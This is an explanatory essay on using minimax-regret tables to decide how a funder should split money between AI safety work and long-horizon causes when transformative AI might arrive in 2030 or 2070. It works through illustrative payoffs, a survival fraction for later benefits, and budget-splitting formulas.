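# Regret tables for dividing money between AI work and long-horizon causes when transformative AI may arrive around 2030 or 2070

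## What a regret table is and what it is asked to decide

A regret table sets out a decision for someone who does not know which of several futures will come about. Each row is a possible action, each column is a possible future, and each cell gives the shortfall, which is how much worse that action does in that future than the best action would have done. The usual rule is to find the largest shortfall in each row and choose the row where it is smallest. Statisticians and economists call this minimax regret, and British energy planners call it least worst regret. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). It appeals mostly to people who must plan far ahead and have no agreed probabilities. Planners in Great Britain, for example, have used it to decide how much electricity generating capacity to secure several years in advance, a case that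 Zachary (2016) works through in detail in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*.

The same tool can help a charitable funder who has to choose between AI work and other causes without knowing how soon AI will transform the world in which the money is used.

### One budget, two causes, an unknown date

An option is anything the funder can do with the budget. Each option has one row in the table, and the full list of options is the menu. For now the menu has two options, and the whole budget goes to one or the other. The AI-focused option (A) is work on AI safety and governance that produces benefits within a few years. The long-horizon option (L) is work outside AI whose benefits come mostly decades later, such as founding an institution or a research field.

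Which of them does more good depends on when AI becomes transformative, meaning that it changes civilisation at large, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. This definition follows *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, who also counts AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. Ord set the threshold this high for planning purposes, because he expects serious disruption to any plan that comes to fruition after it. L is exposed to that disruption. Giving What We Can, the charitable-giving organisation that Ord launched with Will MacAskill in 2009, took 17 years to grow past 10,000 members, and a project that starts today on that schedule would mature in the 2040s.

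Nobody knows the arrival date, the year in which AI becomes transformative. Ord's median is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that forecasts from prediction markets and models of computing power centred on the 2030s, while a large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Some of that spread, but not all, comes from people forecasting different things. The review advises planners to draw scenarios from the forecasts rather than optimise for one date.

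Each column of a regret table represents one scenario, which is a possible arrival date for transformative AI. The example uses 2030 and 2070. Both dates lie inside Ord's interval, and they are far enough apart to favor opposite ways of dividing the money.

This layout assumes that the funder decides only once and that the decision does not change the scenarios. Anderson and Zachary (2022) make the same assumptions for infrastructure planning in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, but they acknowledge that real decisions are made in sequence and can make the future they favour more likely. The second assumption seems tolerable for one funder's budget, but it would not be for a government, whose AI policy might well change when transformative AI arrives.

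### Building the table

The first step is to fill in the payoffs. A payoff is the good the whole budget does under a given option and scenario, in welfare units. The numbers below are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Payoff | Arrival in 2030 | Arrival in 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused option (A) | 140 | 30 |
| Long-horizon option (L) | 60 | 90 |

A does more than twice as much good as L if transformative AI arrives in 2030, but L does three times as much good as A if it arrives in 2070. The choice is difficult because neither option is better in both columns.

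The second step turns payoffs into regrets. Regret is the best payoff available in a scenario minus the payoff of the option chosen. Write u(a, s) for the payoff of option a in scenario s. Then

R(a, s) = [max over b of u(b, s)] − u(a, s),

where b runs over every option on the menu. The calculation goes column by column. In the 2030 column the best payoff is 140, so A has a regret of 140 − 140 = 0 and L has a regret of 140 − 60 = 80. In the 2070 column the best payoff is 90, so A has a regret of 90 − 30 = 60 and L has a regret of 0.

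The last step goes along the rows. An option's worst regret is its largest regret over all scenarios.

| Regret | Arrival in 2030 | Arrival in 2070 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused option (A) | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Long-horizon option (L) | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest worst regret, so the funder chooses A, 60 against 80.

A regret of zero means that no other option in the table would have done better in that scenario, though the outcome may still have been bad. Because regret depends on which options are compared, adding a new option can change the regrets of the old ones.

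As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a regret table with AI work and other causes in the rows and arrival dates in the columns, although a funder could easily have an unpublished one. The closest work is *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a preprint that uses worst regret to set the share of computing power that goes to AI safety research. Its scenarios are thirteen sets of assumptions about the technology, such as how productive safety work is or how far it spills over into more capable systems, and it measures regret in percentage points of catastrophe probability. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares how much a given effort to make AI go well achieves under early and late arrival, leaving aside how likely each is. This comparison is close to filling in the table's payoffs, but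 only for AI work.

### The same payoffs under two other rules

Minimax regret is one way among several to get from payoffs to a choice, and the alternatives do not all agree with it.

Maximin is the rule that picks the option with the best worst payoff. A's worst payoff is 30, in 2070, and L's is 60, in 2030, so a maximin funder chooses L. This guarantees that the budget does at least 60 units of good, whatever the arrival date. But the funder gives up 80 units if AI arrives in 2030, and maximin gives that loss no weight.

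Expected value needs a probability for each scenario. At even odds, A is worth (140 + 30) / 2 = 85 and L is worth (60 + 90) / 2 = 75, so the funder chooses A.

With two options and two scenarios, minimax regret always picks the same option as expected value at even odds, so their agreement here is not independent confirmation. A has the smaller worst regret because its lead over L in 2030 (80) is bigger than L's lead over A in 2070 (60). This is equivalent to A's two payoffs having the larger sum, 170 against 150, and expected value at even odds also picks the option with the larger sum. A funder who uses minimax regret on such a table to avoid assigning probabilities therefore chooses as if the two dates were equally likely. The equivalence does not hold in general for larger tables.

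### A scenario that is bad whatever the funder does

The disagreement between maximin and minimax regret extends beyond one table, and is clearest when one scenario is worse than the other for reasons unrelated to the funder.

Suppose transformative AI arrives in 2030 when the world is unprepared and causes damage of 100 welfare units, but the funder's budget is far too small to affect this damage. If the payoffs measure how the world goes overall, both entries in the 2030 column fall by 100.

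| | Payoff, 2030 | Payoff, 2070 | Worst payoff | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 140 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| L, original | 60 | 90 | 60 | 80 |
| A, 2030 lowered by 100 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| L, 2030 lowered by 100 | −40 | 90 | −40 | 80 |

The maximin choice has switched from L to A, even though what the money achieves hasn't changed. A still achieves 80 units more than L in 2030, and L still achieves 60 units more than A in 2070. The switch happens once the subtraction exceeds 30. Regret doesn't change, because the constant is subtracted from both the best payoff in the column and the payoff of the chosen option, so it cancels. At even odds, both options lose 50 in expected value, so A stays ahead by 10.

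TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) calls this property "bonus invariance". If the decision-maker receives a bonus or a penalty that does not depend on the choice, the choice should stay the same. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, illustrates this with a guessing game about coins. The player pays a tax of 10 or receives a bonus of 20 depending on which coins are on the table, and then pays a penalty for a wrong guess. The loss excludes the tax and the bonus because the player's decision cannot affect them.

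Minimax regret uses only the differences between options within a scenario. This is a considerable practical advantage for a table about AI, because the funder does not have to estimate the general state of the world after transformative AI, which is about the hardest part of the problem to estimate. Anderson and Zachary describe the same advantage in energy planning, where a scenario in which homes heat with hydrogen brings huge infrastructure costs that have nothing to do with how many power stations to build. They also point out that if all decisions do badly in one disaster scenario, a planner who looks only at the worst cost will choose whatever is least bad in that scenario, even when the gain there is tiny and the losses in the other scenarios are large. Puppe and Schlag (2006) treat this fixation on the lowest payoffs as a central objection to maximin.

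A defender of maximin could reply, perhaps with some merit, that help is most needed in the worst future. If a piece of work does more good in a ruined world, the funder should enter a higher payoff for it in that column, and the regrets will then reflect the wider gap between the options. But the ruin itself affects every row alike, so it should not determine the choice.

Anderson and Zachary tested how much the choice of rule matters on average, using two equally likely scenarios, three possible decisions, and six costs drawn at random between 0 and 1. Choosing by worst cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and choosing by worst regret gave 0.329, a modest improvement of about 4%. Random numbers produce few of the disaster columns that lead the worst-cost rule (maximin) to foolish choices.

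### Savage's proposal

Savage arrived at the rule while reviewing *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) by Abraham Wald, a statistician who had worked with him in a wartime research group at Columbia University. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, recounts that the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* commissioned an informal exposition of Wald's theory from Savage, and that the resulting 1951 article became more than a review. In it, Savage replaced Wald's technical apparatus with acts, states of the world and consequences, illustrated them with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella, and defined the loss of an act in a state by the regret formula given above.

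Wald worked with negative income, which is the payoff with its sign reversed, so minimising the largest negative income is the same as maximin. Savage objected that this was "ultra-pessimistic". He took little credit for the change to regret in his 1954 book (of which the 1972 volume is a revised edition). Wald had thought the typical problem was one in which the best attainable income in every state is zero, and in such problems regret equals negative income.

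Savage argued against Wald's version with the example of a man who suspects that his ladder is defective. He can throw it away and buy another, which costs 1 unit in any case, or he can use it, which gains him 1 unit if it is sound and loses him 10 through injury if it is not. Suppose, for illustration, that he can first run a test that catches nine defective ladders in ten and wrongly condemns one sound ladder in ten. If he follows the test result, his average payoff with a defective ladder is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9, which is worse than the certain −1 from discarding it. So under maximin he throws the ladder away whatever the test shows. Minimizing the worst regret leads him, more sensibly, to follow the test, because his worst regret is then only 0.9, compared with 2 if he always discards the ladder and 9 if he always uses it. Savage thought that a rule under which evidence makes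 no difference was untenable for statistics, and his objection seems right.

As Giocoli tells it, Savage defended minimax regret in 1951 as a rule for groups who must act together and cannot agree on probabilities, because it keeps the greatest violence to anyone's opinion as small as possible. He did not claim that it finds the best act. The funder's table can naturally be read as describing such a group, a board on which one trustee is certain of 2030 and another is certain of 2070. Choosing A gives the 2070 trustee 60 units of regret, judged by that trustee's own beliefs, and choosing L gives the 2030 trustee 80, so the rule favors A. Savage also saw a weakness in the group version and called it "flagrantly undemocratic", since nine trustees certain of 2070 would carry no more weight than one.

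Savage wrote in the 1954 book that the rule tends to seem acceptable when the smallest worst loss is quite small compared with what the other serious candidates could lose. In the funder's table, the smallest worst loss is 60, which is not small compared with 80, so by his standard the table gives A only a modest lead. A set of options that included a better compromise could help the funder much more. In his 1971 preface to the later edition, Savage listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

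### A calculated loss and a feeling

Savage wrote "loss" instead of "regret" because he found "regret" "charged with emotion" and feared readers would think the person necessarily finds out about the loss. People still use "regret", and the confusion he feared does occur.

Bonanno (2021) shows in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* that the two meanings can lead to different choices. His example has three actions and three states, with these payments in dollars.

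| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Action 2 | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 4 | 18 | 7 |

The ordinary calculation gives worst regrets of 20, 9 and 12, so minimax regret picks action 2. But suppose the person learns only how much money she received, and feels regret only when she knows she could have done better. If she takes action 1 and gets $10, she cannot tell whether she is in state 1, where she made the best choice, or state 2, where she missed out on $20, so she feels no regret. The most regret she can feel from action 1 drops to 5, and minimax regret now picks action 1. People seem to behave this way. Bonanno cites an experiment in which job recruits bargaining over a bonus accepted low offers more readily when a deal would spare them from learning what their best alternative had been worth.

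Regret theory is a separate body of work about the feeling of regret. David Bell, and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, founded it in 1982 to explain how people actually choose between gambles with known probabilities. The shared name has caused some confusion about dates. Zachary traces least worst regret to those 1982 papers, but Savage had published the formula three decades earlier.

A funder has good reason to define regret as the calculated loss rather than the feeling. Grant-makers seldom find out what the grants they did not make would have achieved, so a foundation that minimised felt regret would have an incentive to fund whatever is hardest to compare with alternatives. If the funder chooses L and transformative AI arrives in 2030, the regret is 80 units of good left undone, even if no one ever works it out.

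## Estimating what each cause achieves if AI arrives early or late

The choice between A and L depends on four payoffs. Their values were assumed in the example, but a real funder would have to estimate them. It is easier to start with L, because its benefits are spread over time and can be divided into those that come before transformative AI arrives and those that come after.

### Splitting a stream of benefits at the arrival date

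Benefits that people receive before transformative AI arrives count in full. Benefits due afterwards may count for less, because by then AI may have solved the problem, killed the people whom the project serves, or changed society so much that the project no longer works. The survival fraction, written q, is the share of those later benefits that still counts. The payoff of an option a under arrival date T is then

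u(a, T) = (benefits of a before T) + q × (benefits of a due from T onwards).

In the example, L produces nothing until 2050 and then 2.25 welfare units a year until 2130. Without disruption, it would produce 80 × 2.25 = 180 units. The illustrative value of q is 1/3.

| Arrival date | Benefits before arrival | Benefits due afterwards | L's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 or earlier | 0 | 180 | 0 + 180/3 = 60 |
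| 2070 | 20 × 2.25 = 45 | 135 | 45 + 135/3 = 90 |
| 2090 | 40 × 2.25 = 90 | 90 | 90 + 90/3 = 120 |

L's payoff is 60 for any AI arrival date up to 2050, because L has delivered nothing by then. After 2050, each year of delay adds 1.5 units to the payoff, because 2.25 units that would have shrunk to a third now count in full.

The formula treats arrival as a single moment, although the change might take decades and reach some places long before others. It also applies the same q to everything due after arrival, whether one year later or sixty. These simplifications seem tolerable in a table with two columns, but they make q an average over very different outcomes. For example, the same research field could be worthless or indispensable in 2071, depending on how the change unfolds.

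The formula fits A less well because AI safety work does most of its good by changing how the arrival goes, and that good has no obvious "before" and "after". The example assigns A its payoffs of 140 and 30 directly, so a funder would have to justify such figures without the formula.

### How far q can move before the choice changes

If A's payoffs stay at 140 and 30 while q varies, L's payoff is 180q if AI arrives in 2030 and 45 + 135q if it arrives in 2070. A's worst regret occurs with arrival in 2070 and equals (45 + 135q) − 30 = 15 + 135q. L's worst regret occurs with arrival in 2030 and equals 140 − 180q. The two are equal when 315q = 125, or q is about 0.40.

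| q | L's payoff, 2030 | L's payoff, 2070 | A's worst regret | L's worst regret | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45 | 15 | 140 | A |
| 0.2 | 36 | 72 | 42 | 104 | A |
| 1/3 | 60 | 90 | 60 | 80 | A |
| 0.4 | 72 | 99 | 69 | 68 | L |
| 0.5 | 90 | 112.5 | 82.5 | 50 | L |

If the whole budget must go to one option, the choice switches from A to L once q passes about 0.40. The example's value of 1/3 is only about 0.06 below that, and nobody can estimate q that precisely. If q exceeds about 0.78, L does more good than A even when AI arrives in 2030, so the funder no longer faces a dilemma.

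The value of q also need not be the same in both columns. A world that AI transforms in 2030 will have had less time to prepare than one transformed in 2070, so less of L's work might survive. If the survival fraction is q₁ for 2030 and q₂ for 2070, L is the better choice when 180q₁ + 135q₂ exceeds 125. If q₁ is 1/3, q₂ has to exceed 0.48, and if q₁ is only 0.2, q₂ has to exceed 0.66. A funder who thinks early arrival is especially destructive therefore has to be quite optimistic about late arrival to prefer L.

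### The case for a q near zero

Some people who work on AI and some funders suspect that transformative AI will make nearly all current work in other fields useless, which would mean q is close to zero in the table. They have three main arguments.

One possibility is that AI will solve the problems itself. A system that can design vaccines and cheap cultured meat might leave little for a malaria charity or an animal-welfare campaign to do. This is plausible where missing knowledge is the main obstacle. But an invention must be manufactured, approved, paid for and adopted before it helps anyone, and more intelligence does not necessarily speed up each of those steps. Effective HIV drugs already exist, for example, but political decisions in the United States have removed much of the money and infrastructure that delivered them.

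AI's effect on factory farming is harder to estimate. Sceptics of a quick AI solution expect the infrastructure for cultured meat to take years to build, but it seems that a much richer world could build many plants at once, perhaps within a couple of years of a good design. Even then, shoppers may refuse the product, and meat companies will also use AI to cut their costs and defend their position. An AI that faithfully serves most people's present preferences might even expand factory farming.

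Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) gives a fuller analysis for poor countries. It is most optimistic about disease and farming. Neglected tropical diseases make up roughly 12% of the global disease burden but attract less than 1% of research spending, and AI could shorten the search for treatments. The report argues that better tools probably won't be enough, though, because a new diagnostic test still needs trained staff, a supply chain and a clinic. Mobile money in East Africa reduced poverty and helped families through shocks, but the evidence that it raised productivity across the economy is much weaker. The report also warns that automation could close off manufacturing as a route out of poverty and that cheap surveillance could entrench bad governments.

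If they are right, poverty will persist in many places after transformative AI arrives, and anti-poverty work will keep much of its value. But their evidence comes from ordinary technologies, and a payment system is a poor guide to AI that doubles the rate of technological progress. Not all these trends raise q, since a government that uses AI to entrench itself could easily shut down an institution that L founded.

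Another argument for a low q is that misaligned AI will destroy everything, so nothing else the funder paid for will matter. This possibility lowers q only in proportion to its probability. If p is the chance that AI's arrival brings such a catastrophe, and q* is the share of L's later benefits that still counts if it doesn't, then q = (1 − p) × q*. Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the following century at 1 in 10. A p of 0.1 makes q only a tenth lower than q*. At a p of 0.5, q exceeds 0.40 only if q* exceeds 0.8. The risk of catastrophe therefore lowers q a lot only for someone who thinks catastrophe quite likely, and that person would probably also raise A's payoff, which affects the table more directly.

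The last argument is that AI will change the world so unpredictably that present plans will be obsolete, so other causes should save their money and wait. But some of what those causes rely on will probably outlast the change, such as facts about whether chickens feel pain or how people make moral decisions. And if a field stops work for ten years, its experts leave. Still, people design projects to fit the world they know, and a random change to that world will more often spoil the fit than improve it, so it is wrong to reply that AI's unknown effects are as likely to help a project as to hinder it. Unpredictability is therefore a reason to lower q, though it also counts against A, whose projects have to fit AI systems and laws that do not exist yet.

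Predictions of total transformation have failed before. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1951 that by the end of the century, barring something quite unforeseeable, humanity would be extinct, reduced to barbarism, or under a single world government. None of this happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional weapons continued to matter. One failed prediction about another technology is weak evidence about AI, but it is a reason not to set q to exactly zero.

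A more moderate position is that transformative AI removes 50 to 90% of the value of other causes. For a project like L, which has delivered nothing by 2030, this means q is between 0.1 and 0.5 in the early column. The switching point of 0.40 is within this range, so a funder who accepts the moderate position still cannot tell which option to choose.

### Work that AI makes more valuable

The value of q can exceed 1. Today the main obstacle to making a biological weapon is knowledge, so restricting the sale of ingredients reduces the danger only somewhat. If AI supplies the knowledge, those restrictions become much more important. Clinical trials could be a similar case. In its June 2026 *Request for Proposals* on global health and transformative AI, the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expects AI to speed up drug design far more than trials, regulatory review or manufacturing.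 Trial sites and regulators in poor countries take a long time to build, and they would matter more if many more promising drugs arrived.

These examples suggest that a funder should estimate q separately for each project. It will tend to be low where a project supplies knowledge that AI could find more cheaply, and higher where success depends on law, politics or culture. The funder should also consider whether a project has opponents who could use AI. Work against malaria has none, but the opponents of an animal-welfare law or a democratic reform will have the same tools as its supporters. A q of 1/3 may be too high if L founds a biology institute, and too low if L founds an institution that trains judges or drug regulators.

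### Outweighed without being undercut

AI work may still be worth more than L even if q is high. Many people who put AI first accept that AI leaves much other work as valuable as before, but they think AI work is worth more. Arguing for a high q therefore addresses only the objection that AI makes L less valuable.

The table represents undercutting as a lower payoff for L and outweighing as a higher payoff for A. If q = 1, AI does no harm to L, and L achieves 180 in both scenarios. A's regret in 2070 is then 180 − 30 = 150. A would still be the minimax-regret choice if its payoff in 2030 were above 330, because L's regret there would then exceed 150. Someone who believes AI work is that valuable can therefore favor A without arguing about q.

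A funder has to make this larger comparison, though people defending other causes against the charge of uselessness can fairly say that it is a different question and too big to answer along the way. Asking only whether AI makes a project useless carries some risk, because the answer will often be no, and the funder may then carry on as before with small adjustments. Regret helps correct this because it compares each option with the best alternative rather than with doing nothing.

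### Quick programmes, slow programmes and the discount rate

Much of the work outside AI does not resemble L. An insecticide-treated bednet lasts about three years, so a funder who buys nets now will see most of the protection before 2030. The payoff is nearly the same in both columns, and q hardly affects it. Deworming is cheap and quick to carry out, but q matters much more for it because most of its estimated value comes from treated children earning more as adults. A funder who applies one q to all of "global health" will badly misjudge either bednets or deworming.

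GiveWell, which recommends charities by their estimated cost-effectiveness, discounts future benefits by 4% a year. In October 2022, Oscar Delaney's *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (OscarD, 2022) argued that this rate made too little allowance for AI. The rate combined 1.7 percentage points for rising incomes, which make extra money less valuable; 0.9 for benefits outside the model that compound over time; and 1.4 for "temporal uncertainty", the chance that some upheaval stops the benefits from appearing. Delaney recalculated only the third part.

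He started from a forecast that gave transformative AI an even chance of arriving within 18 years. If the annual chance x is constant, then (1 − x)¹⁸ = 0.5, and x is about 3.8%. That is 2.4 percentage points above GiveWell's 1.4%. He rounded the difference up to 3 points to allow for other upheavals, which gave a total rate of 7%. This rate cuts the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming charities by 45 to 46%. A later forecast, with an even chance within 37 years, led him to a rate of 5% and a cut of 19%.

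A yearly chance of arrival works as a discount rate in this way only if benefits due after arrival count for nothing, meaning q is zero. Delaney's method gives a benefit due in 18 years a weight of 0.5, because AI has an even chance of arriving first. If q is 1/3, the weight is 0.5 + 0.5/3, or about 0.67, and the AI part of the discount rate starts at 3.8% × (1 − 1/3), or roughly 2.5% a year. A single rate combines the probability of arrival with the damage that arrival does, whereas in a regret table each arrival date has its own column, so only the damage goes into the cell.

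MichaelStJules, a commenter on OscarD's proposal, made nearly this objection. He argued that transformative AI might take years to affect the poorest countries, so the chance that it has arrived somewhere is too large a discount to apply to people living there. He added that saving a life could become more valuable if AI makes lives longer or better, and that only the chance of extinction or global catastrophe should reduce the value of life-saving programmes. The point matters even for bednets, because a child saved by a net in 2028 will live most of her life after a 2030 arrival. A funder who counts years of life rather than lives saved therefore has to apply q to most of those years. Delaney conceded that a slow spread of AI would weaken his conclusion. Another commenter thought the delay would be too short to change the rate by more than a few points.

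In that discussion, GiveWell only thanked Delaney for his entry, and as of October 2026 it does not seem to have raised the rate because of AI. Rethink Priorities reviewed the rate in 2023, but *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* covers temporal uncertainty only briefly because the reviewers expected to make more progress elsewhere. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026) collects three expert evaluations of that review and still discusses a 4% rate. Sanjay Joshi of SoGive, another charity evaluator, tentatively recommended 4.8%, mostly to allow for catastrophic risks, and calculated that this would lower the value of deworming by about 15%. Earlier in 2026, GiveWell lowered the cost-effectiveness it requires of a grant from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times. It explained in *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that it expected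 more money, and did not cite AI timelines as a reason.

Coefficient Giving has gone further, although AI was not its main reason either. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced that the funder was lowering its bar for global health grants from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. A grant at the new bar has to do as much good per dollar as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or save a year of healthy life for every $100. The most important reason was that Coefficient Giving expects other donors and its main backer, Good Ventures, to have much more to give in future, so it makes sense to spend more now. It called the advance of AI "a secondary factor". If the transition to advanced AI goes safely, the world could become so rich that it needs much less health and development aid, so a fixed pot of money does more good if it is spent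 sooner.

This is a claim about when to give, and it does not directly imply a low q. The expected wealth would make later grants less useful, but it would not necessarily cancel the later benefits of a grant made today. It would reduce q mainly where those benefits are extra income, as in deworming. Coefficient Giving has also left most of its health work unchanged. In the same *Request for Proposals*, it acknowledged that the vast majority of its work on health, science and growth does not focus on transformative AI, and invited research on how cost-effectiveness estimates should change. It expected to spend $10 to 30 million on the whole call, compared with the $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations.

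### A slow project with a good chance of finishing in time

In his Forethought essay, Ord applies similar reasoning to a single project, writing a book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, including the time to write it, publish it and wait for people to read it. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a new book would keep 80% of the expected value it would have if AI were no concern. He hesitated to write *The Precipice* because he feared advanced AI was too close, but he is now glad he wrote it.

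The 80% should not go into a regret table as it stands, because it is an average over arrival dates and assumes that a book is worthless if AI comes first. For a book that takes effect in 2031, the 2030 cell would contain q times the book's value and the 2070 cell nearly all of it. Applying the 20% discount to both cells would build the chance of early arrival into the payoffs, but a regret table is supposed to avoid using probabilities. Ord's arithmetic also discounts a five-year project much less than it would discount L, which delivers nothing before 2050.

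He concludes more broadly that a discount of this size will often leave the ranking unchanged, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that an option that takes five to ten years to pay off, and was the best before considering AI timelines, remains the best about half the time. He also warns that AI safety and governance are more neglected now than they will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. This greater neglect is a reason to raise A's early payoff, regardless of what happens to L.

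### What AI work achieves under early and late arrival

A's cells depend on how much the budget can change the transition and on how much that change is worth. The best available estimates of what the change is worth are in the Forethought note on leverage, by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill. They estimate how good the future would be by default if AI does not take over, as a multiplier between 0 and 1, for each of three dates for the full automation of AI research. That automation would probably come somewhat before transformative AI as Ord defines it.

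| Multiplier on the value of the future | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Each multiplier is the product of four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly everything, that the world avoids other catastrophes, that enough people with good enough values hold power, and that those people don't go wrong when reflecting on their values or combining them with other people's. For 2027, Taylor's figures are 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which multiply to 0.21. MacAskill's figure for good enough values is much lower, at 16%, which accounts for most of the gap between their multipliers. For 2045, Taylor's published probabilities multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14, so the drop after 2035 should be a little smaller than the table shows.

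Taylor and MacAskill both rate arrival in 2035 highest. They think that very early arrival makes an extreme concentration of power more likely, and that late arrival gives authoritarian governments, especially China's, more influence over the outcome. Preventing a takeover is worth more when the future it protects is better, so someone should concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce takeover risk there by at least 29% more than in the 2035 scenario, using Taylor's figures, or 54% more, using MacAskill's.

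These multipliers leave out how much risk a given budget can remove and how likely each date is, so they aren't payoffs, but they give a rough check on the example. A's payoff of 140 in 2030 is 4.7 times its payoff of 30 in 2070. Between 2027 and 2045, Taylor's multiplier falls by a factor of 1.5 and MacAskill's hardly falls at all. If the same pattern held between 2030 and 2070, most of A's early advantage would have to come from the budget removing more risk when AI arrives early.

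Forethought gives different advice to people who can do the work themselves and to people who pay for it. Experienced researchers and policymakers can start at once, and they are scarcer than money when time is short. Taylor and MacAskill therefore think such people should probably concentrate on early arrival, but advise funders to concentrate on dates closer to 2035. Money takes longer to use well, because new organisations have to hire and train people, and it is hard to find projects that could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. A slower transition might also allow funders to pay for large amounts of AI labour on safety research.

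This could change the funder's choice, because A's lead is small. If L's payoff is 60 early and 90 late, A's worst regret is 60, and L's worst regret is A's early payoff minus 60. The funder would therefore choose L if A's early payoff fell from 140 to below 120, a drop of about a seventh. Difficulty in spending the money before 2030 could easily cause a drop that large.

The payoff also depends on the kind of AI work. Taylor and MacAskill distinguish preventing an AI takeover from improving the future if no takeover happens, for example by preventing coups that use AI or helping society reason better. They expect the second kind to achieve most if AI arrives in ten years or more, mainly because the world is then more likely to survive to benefit from it. If A consists largely of such work, its payoff in 2070 could be well above 30.

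Work aimed at early arrival keeps some of its value if AI arrives late. It trains researchers who can move on to other problems, and a commenter on Ord's Forethought essay expects it to transfer to longer timelines better than work for long timelines transfers to short ones. But the work loses some value because governments and other donors will have had longer to take up the problem and may solve much of it without the funder's help. The people who now have close ties to the leading AI companies may also have lost their influence by then, especially if other companies or governments have taken the lead.

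Taylor and MacAskill acknowledge that their estimates are fragile. They initially expected that later arrival would mean a better future, but changed their minds during the exercise. They think that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily rank the shortest timeline highest. Their estimates also stop at 2045, so a funder has to extrapolate another 25 years to fill in the 2070 column. If A's payoff in that column were below 10 instead of 30, the choice would again switch to L.

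## Dividing the budget and revising the division

The choice between A and L is fragile, since a survival fraction of 0.40 instead of 1/3 is enough to move the entire budget. Much of this fragility comes from requiring one option to receive everything. A funder who can divide the money has less to lose from a wrong estimate.

### The split that makes the two regrets equal

Let the AI share, a, be the fraction of the budget that goes to A, with the rest going to L. Assume for now that returns are constant, so half the money does half the good. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, the divided budget achieves 140a + 60(1 − a). A alone would have achieved 140, so the regret is 80(1 − a). If it arrives in 2070, the divided budget achieves 30a + 90(1 − a). L alone would have achieved 90, so the regret is 60a.

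A larger AI share lowers the 2030 regret and raises the 2070 regret, so the worst regret is smallest where the two are equal:

80(1 − a) = 60a, which gives a = 80/140, or about 57%.

| AI share | Regret, 2030 | Regret, 2070 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 25% | 60 | 15 | 60 |
| 50% | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 57% | 34.3 | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| 75% | 20 | 45 | 45 |
| 100% | 0 | 60 | 60 |

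In this illustrative table, dividing the money can cut the worst regret from 60 to 34.3. An even split already cuts it to 40, so the exact percentage matters less than the decision to divide. The division that gives 34.3 also suits the board with one trustee certain of 2030 and another certain of 2070, because both expect the same loss from it.

The same steps work for any two options if each is the better one in one of the scenarios. Write r_L for L's regret under early arrival and r_A for A's regret under late arrival. The divided budget then has regrets of (1 − a) × r_L and a × r_A, which are equal when

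a = r_L / (r_L + r_A).

The worst regret at that point is r_L × r_A / (r_L + r_A). A's share grows with what the funder would lose by leaving A out.

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the economist Charles Manski gives the same formula for a planner who divides a population between two treatments without knowing which is better. Dividing the population guarantees that some people get the worse treatment, but it avoids the risk of giving that treatment to everyone.

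Dividing the budget can remove at most half of the worst regret that the better single option would leave. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, calculated what a planner loses by having to pick a single treatment. In his units, the two treatments have worst regrets of z and 1 − z, and dividing lowers the planner's worst regret from the smaller of these to z(1 − z). This multiplies the smaller regret by the larger, which is at least a half. Dividing removes exactly half when the two regrets are equal, and very little when one is much bigger than the other. In the funder's case it removes 43%.

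A divided budget also changes gradually as the estimates change. If q is 0.40, an undivided budget goes entirely to L, but the AI share of a divided budget only falls to 50%. The AI share is 38% if q is 0.5 and 90% if q is 0. If A achieved nothing in 2070, the share would still be 47%. Dividing the budget doesn't reduce the uncertainty about q, but an error of 0.1 moves roughly a tenth of the money instead of all of it.

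Minimax regret no longer agrees with expected value at even odds. The expected payoff of the divided budget is 75 + 10a, which is highest when everything goes to A. Such a funder would see the 57% split as a sacrifice of 4.3 units, 80.7 against 85. A maximin funder does divide the money, because A and L do badly in different scenarios, but gives only 21% to A, which guarantees 77.1 units whatever the date. (In Manski's setting both treatments can turn out at their worst together, and there maximin puts everyone on one of them.)

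### When each extra dollar does less

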